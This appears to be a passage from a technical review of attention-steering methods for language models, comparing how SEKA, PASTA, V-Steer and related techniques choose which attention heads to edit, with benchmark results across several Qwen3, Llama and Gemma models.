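Adding δ to a head's value vector at a token that receives attention weight a adds aW_Oδ to the residual stream, where W_O is the head's output matrix. The Jacobian can then estimate the downstream effect. Its estimates hold only for small changes and are least reliable for key edits because of the softmax, so they still need to be tested with a full-strength edit.

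### Choosing heads

The rules for choosing heads measure quite different things:

| Rule | Example | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | SEKA | How far a head's keys move when the question becomes relevant | Whether the movement changes attention |
| Continuous weight | PRISM-Δ | The same movement, for keys or values | The same, and whether the output uses changed values |
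| Classifier accuracy | Edits to head outputs in the answer-letter audit | How well a label can be read from a head's output | Whether later layers use that information |
| Contribution to the next token | V-Steer | How much a head's reading of an instruction raises the likeliest first token | Effects through later layers and on later tokens |
| Trial steering | PASTA | The score after editing one head alone | How heads act together |

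SEKA's threshold largely determines how deep in the model the edits occur. In Qwen3-4B, Ge and colleagues found that it excluded 108 of the 288 key-value heads, including 90% of the heads in early layers. Small changes in the threshold can also greatly change the number of heads edited. On the long prompts, raising it from 0.16 to 0.18 reduced the number in Qwen3-8B from 58 to 31. Li and colleagues got the most even results across answer positions with thresholds of 0.165 and 0.17, which selected 48 and 41 heads respectively.

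The evidence that the threshold picks useful heads is mixed. With random directions, applying the threshold improved the main score in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. But on CounterFact, Qwen3-14B scored 95.3% without it and 86.3% with it. Applying the threshold also means editing fewer heads, so any gains could come from that rather than from choosing better heads. V-Steer tested the choice of heads more directly by comparing its selected heads with random and rejected ones.

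Classifier accuracy has the same weakness for choosing heads as for choosing layers. In the answer-letter audit on Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could read the heads chosen this way, but editing them did not steer the model.

Trial steering measures what the user cares about, but it is slow. Li and colleagues compared PASTA's search, which took about two hours, with two ways of applying SEKA's rule to PASTA that took one to two minutes. PASTA's average score over five models and three benchmarks was 74.7% with the search, and 74.9% and 75.2% with the two faster methods.

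Individual results differ widely despite those similar averages. On CounterFact, Qwen3-4B scored 97.2% with the search and about 83% with the quick versions. On Pronoun Change, Gemma3-4B scored 16.1% with the search, 67.4% with one quick version and 21.9% with the other. For PASTA at least, the best rule depends on the model and the task, so testing a few candidate sets of heads on validation data is probably more useful than a long search by a single rule.
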